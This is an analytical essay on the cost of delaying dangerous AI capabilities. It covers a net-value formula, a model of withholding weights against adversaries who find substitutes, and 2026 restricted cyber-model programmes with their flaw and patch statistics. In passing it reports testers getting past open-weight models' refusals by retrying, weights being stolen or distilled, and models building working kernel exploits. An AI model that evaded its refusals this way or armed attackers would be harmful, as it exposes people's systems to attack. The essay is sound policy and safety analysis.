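# What Delay Costs: Counting Forgone Benefits When Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Held Back

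## What goes on each side of the ledger

Many artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are dual-use. A capability that helps a chemist design a medicine can also help someone else design a poison. Developers and governments respond to this danger with restrictions, meaning any measures that keep a capability from some users for a time. A company may give access only to vetted customers, keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on its own servers, train the model to refuse certain requests, or pause work on stronger models.

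These measures delay both misuse and good uses of the same capability. A forgone benefit is one that the restriction delays or prevents. The net value of delay is the harm it avoids minus the benefits it postpones or prevents, measured in a single unit such as lives, life-years or dollars.

It would be better to hold back only the harmful uses. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this hopeless in 1955, saying that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He added that attempts to keep a technique secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy finds some comfort in that figure because, if transformative AI is close, several years in which protective technology runs ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable.

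### Three uses that wait along with the misuse

The medical example comes from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, which mostly helped people with everyday health questions. The filter continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work.

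Honest and dishonest work can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a weapon-maker abilities available nowhere else. Because misuse might be catastrophic, it accepted that its filter would also hinder biologists. Anthropic's post doesn't estimate how much research the filter held up or how many attacks it prevented. Vetted life scientists can now apply for advanced biology capabilities, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, and concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

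In basic science, the restriction may be on the training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA that can predict the effects of genetic changes. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that can infect human cells. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) note in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a similar loss in ESM3, a protein model whose developers excluded viral proteins. As a result, the models are less useful both to virologists who want to know which mutations would make a circulating virus fitter and to anyone who hopes to build a fitter virus.

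The defensive example comes from software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would keep a model named Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in programs. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A criminal who knew of the flaw could have taken firewalls down, but the maintainers learned of it first and issued a patch. A defender is a person or organisation that uses a capability to prevent or repair harm. At first, only the launch partners and about 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview for defence, so the restriction kept the model from all other defenders as well as from criminals. Anthropic has since widened access, and *Expanding Project Glasswing*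 predicts more such cases because many capabilities can "empower attackers and defenders alike".

### The basic sum

With six quantities one can put both sides together:

Net value of delay = L × h − D × b + r × S

- L is the number of years by which the restriction delays misuse, and h is the harm that misuse would do in a year.
- D is the number of years by which it delays legitimate use, and b is the benefit of a year's legitimate use.
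- r is the lasting cut in the probability of a catastrophe, and S is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

L and D differ because the same restriction can last longer for some people than for others. An attacker may find a substitute, such as a rival's model or stolen weights, well before the restriction ends, which shortens L. A developer that gives hospitals early access shortens D.

Catastrophe has its own term because delay only postpones some harms but prevents others entirely. Clancy gives the example of a philanthropist whose grants speed up science and so bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer new bioweapons. Without the grants, the attacks might have come later, or they might never have come if AI had produced a defence in the meantime. L × h covers attacks that are only postponed, while the gain from preventing a disaster entirely belongs in r × S.

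Trump and colleagues argue that a pause matters only if people can use it to fix problems. This seems right for the catastrophe term, because if nothing changes during the pause, the disaster is as likely afterwards as it was before. The claim is too strong for ordinary misuse, since six months without attacks spares the people who would have been harmed in that time, even if nobody uses the pause well. r can also be negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI pauses in which a pause that starts late enough raises the total risk.

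Economists usually write such a comparison as a flow over time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines the welfare that results from a policy for releasing a model as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) and H(t) are the benefit and the expected harm at time t, the factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later effects, and I is a one-time irreversible loss. Subtracting W without the restriction from W with it leaves three differences, which correspond to the three terms of the basic sum: less harm, less benefit and a smaller irreversible loss.

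An irreversible loss is one that later action cannot undo. Extinction is the extreme case. Releasing weights that prove dangerous is another example, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Commey reserves I for expected losses of this sort and counts ordinary misuse in H(t). Anyone who fills in the basic sum must likewise avoid counting the same death in both h and S.

### An invented example

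Suppose a developer withholds a biology model (all numbers here are invented). Criminals find another route after six months, so L is 0.5, and their misuse would kill 2,000 people a year. Legitimate researchers wait a year, and a year of their work with the model would save 5,000 lives. The restriction then prevents 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 deaths but fails to save 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 lives, a net loss of 4,000 lives.

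Now add a catastrophe. Suppose the year of waiting lowers, for good, the chance of losing all 8 billion people alive by one in a million. That is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and the net value of delay goes from −4,000 to +4,000. (Some moral views would also count the people who would have lived later, which makes S far larger.)

| Version of the invented example | Misuse deaths avoided | Rescues forgone | Catastrophe term | Net value of delay |
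|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1,000 | 5,000 | none | −4,000 |
| Catastrophe risk falls by one in a million | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | +4,000 |
| Benefits 30 years later, 3% discount rate | 1,000 | about 2,060 | none | about −1,060 |
| Benefits 30 years later, 7% discount rate | 1,000 | about 660 | none | about +340 |
| Half of legitimate use exempt, no discounting | 1,000 | 2,500 | none | −1,500 |

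Break-even risk is the level of risk at which the benefits of proceeding equal the expected harm. In the example, proceeding immediately saves a net 4,000 lives, excluding the risk of catastrophe. Dividing that by 8 billion people gives a break-even risk of one in two million. Delay is better if releasing immediately raises the chance of catastrophe by more than that. Nobody could use records of past events to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in five million, but only the first would justify delay here.

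A break-even figure is still useful because it replaces the question "how large is the risk?" with an easier one, "is the risk above or below this line?". In Clancy's model, for example, if civilisation-ending disasters are left out, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15% to the yearly death rate.

The next two rows of the table again leave out the catastrophe, but now the misuse happens immediately and the rescues come 30 years later, perhaps because the research needs a long chain of further work. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later gains and losses count for less than present ones. At 3%, a life saved in 30 years counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or about 0.41 of a life saved today, so the 5,000 rescues count as about 2,060. Delay is still worse, by about 1,060. At 7%, the rescues count as about 660, and delay is better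 by about 340. The two options are equal at a rate near 5.5%.

Those two rows assume the same technology and differ only in the weight placed on the future. Whether a life saved in 30 years should count for less than a life saved now is a moral question that data on AI cannot settle. Although discounting can favour delay, a higher rate weakens the case for waiting when the benefits would come soon and the catastrophe much later.

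In the last row, the developer exempts half of the legitimate users, there is no discounting, and the benefits come at once, as in the basic case. The forgone rescues fall to 2,500 and the net loss from delay falls to 1,500 lives. This assumes that the exempt half would have produced half the benefit and that no criminal gets an exemption.

Forgone benefits also shrink when a late model delays patients less than it delays researchers. Pass-through is the share of a delay in a capability that becomes a delay in the benefit people receive. If a laboratory designs a molecule a year late, but no clinic could have tested it for two years anyway, patients lose nothing and pass-through is zero. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that speeding up drug development often depends more on easing policy and operational bottlenecks than on better science. In software, Trump and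 colleagues observe that people can discover flaws faster than institutions can check and repair them. Where such a backlog exists, a delay in finding flaws need not delay patches. In the invented basic case, a pass-through of 20% would cut the forgone rescues from 5,000 to 1,000 and bring the net value of delay to zero.

A long lag does not imply low pass-through. If every drug takes 30 years to get from design to patient, a design that comes a year late still delays the drug by a year.

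### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

A delay can postpone a benefit for a population, but some of its members lose that benefit permanently. If a vaccine arrives a year late, it will still save as many people a year from then on as it would have without the delay, but the people it would have saved during the wait die. D × b is the number of those people. The same arithmetic applies to a treatment that spreads slowly. If every stage of its spread happens a year later, the total number of people saved falls by the number it saves per year once its spread is complete.

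Other benefits can wait with little harm. A patch that comes a month late does no damage if nobody attacks in that month, and a proof in pure mathematics is as useful next year as this year. At the other extreme, some restrictions have no end date, including the gap in Evo 2's training data. As long as that gap lasts and nobody fills it by other means, D keeps growing and the total forgone benefit increases by b each year.

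Supporters of delay can point out that waiting keeps a choice open, because a developer can release a model later but can never take back released weights. Keeping that choice open does not help the people who die in the meantime, and their deaths are also irreversible. Extinction differs from those deaths in its scale and in leaving nobody to recover from it.

The harms from releasing a capability are also easier to see than the benefits lost by holding it back. An attack that kills 1,000 people has a date and a place, so investigators can trace it and, if a model helped, name the developer. People who die because a treatment came too late die of a disease they already had, in many countries, among tens of millions of other deaths that year. Doctors cannot tell which of them the treatment would have saved, and their relatives do not know that it could have come sooner. A developer concerned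 about blame will therefore tend to give forgone benefits too little weight.

The benefits of holding a capability back are also easy to undercount. If a model's refusal to help prevents a pandemic, nobody can say that the refusal saved them, and the company that built the safeguard will hear mainly from the customers it turned away.

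## Withholding a model's weights: who is actually delayed

In the invented example, criminals found another route to the withheld biology model after six months, while legitimate researchers waited a year. Commey built his welfare model around this difference in waiting times. He considers a developer that already has a dual-use AI model and is deciding what to do with the weights, and he ranks the options by their effect on society as a whole. Restriction delays only the people who lack a substitute, so he begins by asking how long each group of users would need to find one.

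### Three groups and four policies

When a model's weights are withheld, a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, has the means to steal them, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign model, or train its own model on the withheld model's answers (distillation). Some of this already happens. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the US government turned to its strongest trade and sanctions tools over conduct that involved fraudulent access to hosted models and smuggled chips.

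Opportunistic misusers would do harm with a model they could download, but they won't make a great effort to get one. Distributed defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that would use the model for protection. They can also look for substitutes, but they usually have less money than a state agency and stay within the law.

The developer has four options:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
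- **Defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone can download the weights when the window closes.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** Everyone can download the weights immediately, with refusals and other default safeguards in place.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** Everyone can download the weights immediately, with few safeguards or none.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights. Opportunists often can't or don't bother. In his baseline figures, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13% less effective.

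For hacking, 62% looks high. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers met few refusals from recent open-weight models and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also did not block offensive hacking. Casual criminals are less persistent than professional testers, but they need no expertise to repeat a request.

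### How long each group waits

Commey gives each group a constant hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a group without an adequate substitute finds one. His illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D = 0.70 a year for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

These rates determine how much access each group keeps under restriction. A group that finds a substitute at time T has the capability from then on. At a discount rate of ρ, that access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ today. Averaging over the possible values of T gives

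A = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

Here 1/ρ is the value of having the capability from day one, as everyone would after an immediate release, and λ/(λ + ρ) is the share of that value a group keeps under restriction. At Commey's discount rate of 35%, adversaries keep 73% and defenders keep 67%. The share rises with λ at any discount rate, so the group that finds substitutes faster keeps a larger share. Restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

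It doesn't follow that the developer should release the weights, because release would also give adversaries the 27% that restriction was denying them and give opportunists a model they had almost no other way of getting.

At Commey's rates, if the weights are withheld, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Release raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunists' chance rises from nearly zero to 100%.

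Adversaries and defenders may also get different amounts of use from the same model. In one of Commey's cases, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from the capability. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders, even though restriction had delayed defenders more. Deciding whether release is worthwhile requires multiplying each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces, then subtracting any irreversible loss.

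### How fast are real substitutes?

Commey lists both waiting times among the quantities nobody has measured. The nearest evidence is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested on hacking by July 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

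Estimates for general ability are a little shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation may lengthen the lag to nine months for Chinese models, so λ partly depends on what governments and developers do.

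All these lags are shorter than the year or more that Commey assumes. But they measure only the time until a substitute becomes available, and a group may need longer to start using it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). A state agency can get those chips more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software.

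However, a volunteer who can use a hosted copy doesn't need the chips. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs about $1.19 at advertised prices with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The evidence is therefore consistent with λ_S > λ_D but doesn't establish it.

### When faster adversaries tip the balance

To see how far the speed of adversaries can change the decision, Commey uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in a straight line with adversaries' capability. He holds everything else fixed and increases λ_S. Controlled access then becomes less attractive, because it prevents less and less. If the two policies change places at all, they do so once, at

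λ_S* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

Release breaks even with control if a share θ of the discounted harm that adversaries would do with immediate access would happen anyway. θ is the amount by which release would be worse than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do with immediate access.

For example, if θ is 0.6 and the discount rate is 35%, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if they would find one in under four months on average.

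The threshold θ may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh all the benefits of release, θ is above 1 and withholding the weights is better even if adversaries already have a substitute. Release is better when the benefits are large enough to push θ below 0, even if adversaries would never find a substitute. Wider participation in defence usually lowers the threshold, because additional maintainers know code, languages and local systems that a small selected group would miss.

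### Whether a head start comes in time

A defender-first window tries to avoid the choice between control and release. Selected defenders get the model first, but they are no safer until they have deployed some protection with it. Commey gives deployment its own rate, μ. For a window of τ years, the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

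μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

He works through a case in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4) and the window lasts one year. The chance of success is 11%. A longer window would hardly help. Adversaries are eight times as fast as defenders, so even with an endless window the chance would be only one in nine. With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, the same formula gives a 70% chance of success for a one-year window.

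Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more confident about such windows. They model a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides get the same AI model, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, but giving it to defenders first puts them a generation ahead. They find that giving defenders early access is the developer's best choice across the range of capability estimates they tried. The estimates came from a panel of language models, which is weak evidence about real attackers.

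The attacker in their game also stays a generation behind until the developer releases the model. If adversaries could find no substitute in Commey's slow-defender case, the one-year window would succeed 39% of the time instead of 11%. Much of the case for a window thus depends on whether adversaries can get a comparable model while it is open. Commey recommends tying the window to tested patches and protected systems, since a year on the calendar says little about whether anyone is safer. (A later section looks at the staged releases of 2026.)

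### The ranking, and how easily it changes

Commey's full model compares all four policies and counts a large gap between adversaries and defenders as disproportionately harmful. He also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of misuse and the size of the irreversible losses. The table gives each policy's welfare at the baseline and the share of combinations in which it was best.

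| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The units are arbitrary, so only the differences matter. The best-scoring window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation. It also scores only slightly better than safeguarded open weights.

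The result for safeguarded release depends on the doubtful estimate that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If they deter less than about 42% and everything else stays at the baseline, safeguarded release ranks below controlled access.

The shares in the table depend on the range of each input, which Commey chose himself rather than estimating from data, so winning 43.6% of the combinations doesn't mean a policy has a 43.6% chance of being the best. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations. When he widened them, it won 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights went from 0.5% to 10.6%.

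The combinations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Commey divided each input's range into quarters and compared the lowest quarter with the highest:

| Input | Controlled access wins, lowest quarter | Controlled access wins, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adversary substitution | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefit scale | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The benefit scale multiplies the extra benefits of wider access, such as privacy, competition and local control. It changes the result at least as much as the speed of adversaries does, so an argument about release that considers only what adversaries can get elsewhere leaves out an equally important factor. Opportunistic misuse changes the result even more, and Commey has not measured it either.

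### A yearly gain against a loss that happens once

Suppose that a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Restriction no longer affects what that state can do, but it still keeps the model from defenders. Commey shows that safeguarded release is then better than control if

yearly gain > ρ × one-off loss

The yearly gain is the added protection plus the other benefits of release, minus the added opportunistic misuse. The one-off loss is the irreversible harm from releasing the weights, assumed to be 0.38 in the baseline.

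If the yearly gain is 0.10, control is better at Commey's discount rate of 35%, because the right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.38 = 0.133. At 5% the right-hand side is only 0.019, so release is better. The two policies are equal at a rate of about 26%. A higher rate reduces the present value of the gains, which arrive every year, but not that of the loss, which the formula counts on the day of release.

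A 35% rate is very hard to defend as a measure of how much less future people's welfare matters, since it halves the weight of an effect every two years. It makes more sense as the speed at which an AI model becomes obsolete. A model that newer ones will soon replace brings only a few years of gains, but any permanent damage from its release would remain after it is replaced.

The comparison also depends on when the loss occurs. If the same loss of 0.38 came ten years after release, its discounted value at the 35% rate would be only about 0.01, and release would be the better option at both rates.

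Commey kept the discount rate fixed in all 2,048 combinations, so the shares he reports don't show this effect. Lowering the discount rate from 35% to 5% in his baseline increases the lead of safeguarded release over controlled access from 0.35 to about 3.5.

Critics dispute that a new release is nearly harmless when a substitute already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warns that small increases can add up. Each release also becomes a substitute that someone can cite to justify the next one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes this complaint about gpt-oss, arguing that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" when it released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones.

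The objection doesn't make the comparison wrong for a single release, because withholding one model cannot remove another that is already public. But a developer that looks at each release separately will miss the cumulative effect. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing alternatives.

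### Substitutes that reach everyone at once

Commey treats the waiting times of adversaries and defenders as independent. This assumption fits theft, which gives only the thief access, but not a rival's open-weight release, which gives both groups access on the same day.

This problem doesn't affect the access result, which depends only on each group's own waiting time. The full ranking changes somewhat, because harm is greatest while adversaries have the capability and defenders don't. If shared releases contribute 0.5 to each group's yearly rate and the totals stay at 0.95 and 0.70, the discounted time during which only adversaries have the capability falls from 0.45 years to 0.29. Controlled access improves from −1.459 to about −1.39, which is still worse than safeguarded release.

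A more serious problem is that controlled access never ends in this model. Defenders may find substitutes, but the public never gets the wider benefits of open weights, and opportunists never get a substitute. Both assumptions are wrong if open-weight models are only months behind.

Suppose instead that a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months whatever the developer does, with the same safeguards, benefits and irreversible loss. At Commey's baseline, immediate release then beats control by only about 0.05, compared with 0.35 when control is assumed to last forever. The choice therefore makes little difference overall, although six months may still matter a great deal to a defender with an urgent flaw to fix.

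### Partial substitutes

In the model, a group also either has an adequate substitute or has none, whereas a real substitute can be good enough for one task and useless for another. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

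A modest difference in capability can decide whether an attack works. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to take over a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on real companies. Still, it shows that a model one generation older may not be an adequate substitute for a particular purpose.

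An adversary attacking neglected software may therefore have a very high λ_S, while one trying to enter a hardened network has a λ_S near zero until open models catch up. Using a single rate for both would overstate how much restriction protects neglected software and understate how much it protects hardened networks. Commey defines a substitute relative to a specified capability, so a developer could calculate λ_S separately for each task.

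### Catastrophe as an input

Commey also assumes the size of the irreversible loss, setting it at 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. He doesn't derive these numbers from the probability of any particular disaster. At the baseline, safeguarded release would rank below controlled access if its loss were above about 0.73. Someone who thinks open weights add even a small risk of ending civilisation would probably enter a much larger number, and the waiting times would hardly matter.

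Controlled access can also cause one-off losses, for example if an attacker compromises the developer or a government takes over the system for political ends. In Commey's analysis, controlled access is the best option in 25.8% of combinations when these losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 12.7% when they are in the highest quarter.

People also disagree about which harms belong in the irreversible term. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that preemptive action makes sense only when waiting for the first warning would be too late, as with a takeover by superintelligent AI but not criminal hacking with open weights. That view would put most hacking in the yearly flow of misuse. AISI describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a persistent and irreversible risk.

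Both descriptions can be true of the same release. Criminals can keep a downloaded model permanently, but the damage it does may be temporary, since a patch can make a particular attack useless. Hacking belongs in the yearly flow to the extent that defenders can repair systems after the first attacks. Where they can't, as with old equipment that nobody updates, the loss is closer to irreversible.

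## Restricted cyber models in 2026: what defenders gained and went without

Commey's defender-first window ends with the public downloading the weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more cautious version, giving their strongest hacking models to selected defenders and then to a wider group without releasing the weights. Claude Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-6 Astra (September) are therefore real cases in which a restriction held back defensive use. Most of the evidence concerns the defenders who were given access.

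### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, launched with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so. Many of the new participants worked in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

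In August Anthropic began giving more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Business customers could have it scan code they owned and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they couldn't prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk, because someone who can only receive a patch can't steer the model towards an attack.

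Since 6 October, vetted users have been able to apply for direct access at one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
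| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

OpenAI has disclosed less about who received access. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI planned to open advanced security work to a group of testers first and to other defenders later, through its Daybreak Blue programme. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies already in its trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers included any hospital or foreign government.

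OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register interest. The subsidy could help defenders who can't afford the tools, but the commitment doesn't show how many have received access.

### What selected defenders found in their own code

Anthropic reported in May that Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

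Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Still, everyone who installed Firefox 150 benefited from the fixes.

Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Assessors had so far rated more than 33,000 of these high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, because only some partners answered its survey.

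The survey is weak evidence for such a multiplier. It rests on 33 reports from organisations that sorted their findings in different ways, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains. Partners with impressive results may also have been more willing to reply. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released at over 9,300. Dividing that by the number of flaws would understate the repair rate, because fewer than half of the respondents said how many flaws they had patched.

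### What happened to the open-source flaws

Anthropic's open-source scans show more clearly the steps between finding a flaw and fixing it. Mythos Preview examined more than 1,000 projects. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked some of the findings before reporting them. The table shows the counts as of 22 May. The figures for reports and patches of all severities come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted at the time on the open-source security mailing list Openwall (2026).

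| Stage | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | not given | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | not given | 1,587 |
| Still rated high or critical after checking | not given | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 75 |

About 91% of the checked findings were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. It also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only completed patches, so it would leave out the slowest repairs.

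By September, the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard had risen to 421. Even if all of them fixed flaws from the 1,596 reported by May, about three-quarters of those reports still had no recorded patch, although the usual 90-day period before public disclosure had passed.

The harshest outside assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck. It counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217 as the project's total number of fixes.

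That can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. The ledger covers Anthropic's open-source scanning and leaves out what partners fix in their own code. It also seems to miss many open-source fixes. In September, VulnCheck itself noticed that the ledger showed 202 fixes while the dashboard showed 421. Also, 217 out of 37,966 is not a repair rate, because May's total in the same series was the 23,019 suspected flaws, and maintainers couldn't fix most of those because nobody had yet checked or reported them.

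VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of findings are real when the ledger marks more than 1,600 as duplicates. Anthropic (2026) calculates the percentage only from findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but in the ledger a "duplicate" is a flaw that Anthropic recorded twice. Flaws that other people already knew about are among the 419 findings marked "withdrawn", which also include several other kinds of error.

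VulnCheck's central complaint still holds after these corrections. Between September and November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Even if it omits half of all fixes, findings still far outpace them.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. In June VulnCheck estimated that, at Anthropic's pace so far, reporting the findings then on file would take about 2.4 years. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that open-source projects can opt into, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, have assessed 25 of its 34 published reports. They decided 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Results from one project aren't enough to establish an error rate, and a rejected report may still describe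 an ordinary bug, but volunteers had to spend time on all 25.

Pass-through is low for projects with such a backlog, because giving Mythos to another hundred bug hunters would mostly lengthen the queue. It is probably higher for companies that repair their own software. In three weeks, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, far more than the 97 open-source patches recorded by May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. An excluded company with engineers to spare could have made good use of a stronger model. Excluded companies weren't defenceless, though, because they could still buy access to the weaker Opus 4.7.

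Volunteer maintainers may have missed out too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and catch flaws before software ships, so a maintainer without access lacks help with the work that is delaying repairs.

After six months of selective access, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, still had many undiscovered bugs. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased security model on it. The model suggested 2,300 possible bugs and reproduced 1,700, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). It turned 948 of them into working attacks, for roughly $1,279 each. Mythos Preview had already found serious kernel flaws in April. OpenAI is now reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. Wider access might have helped defenders find some of these bugs sooner, but a criminal with the same model could have found them just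 as cheaply.

### Who went without

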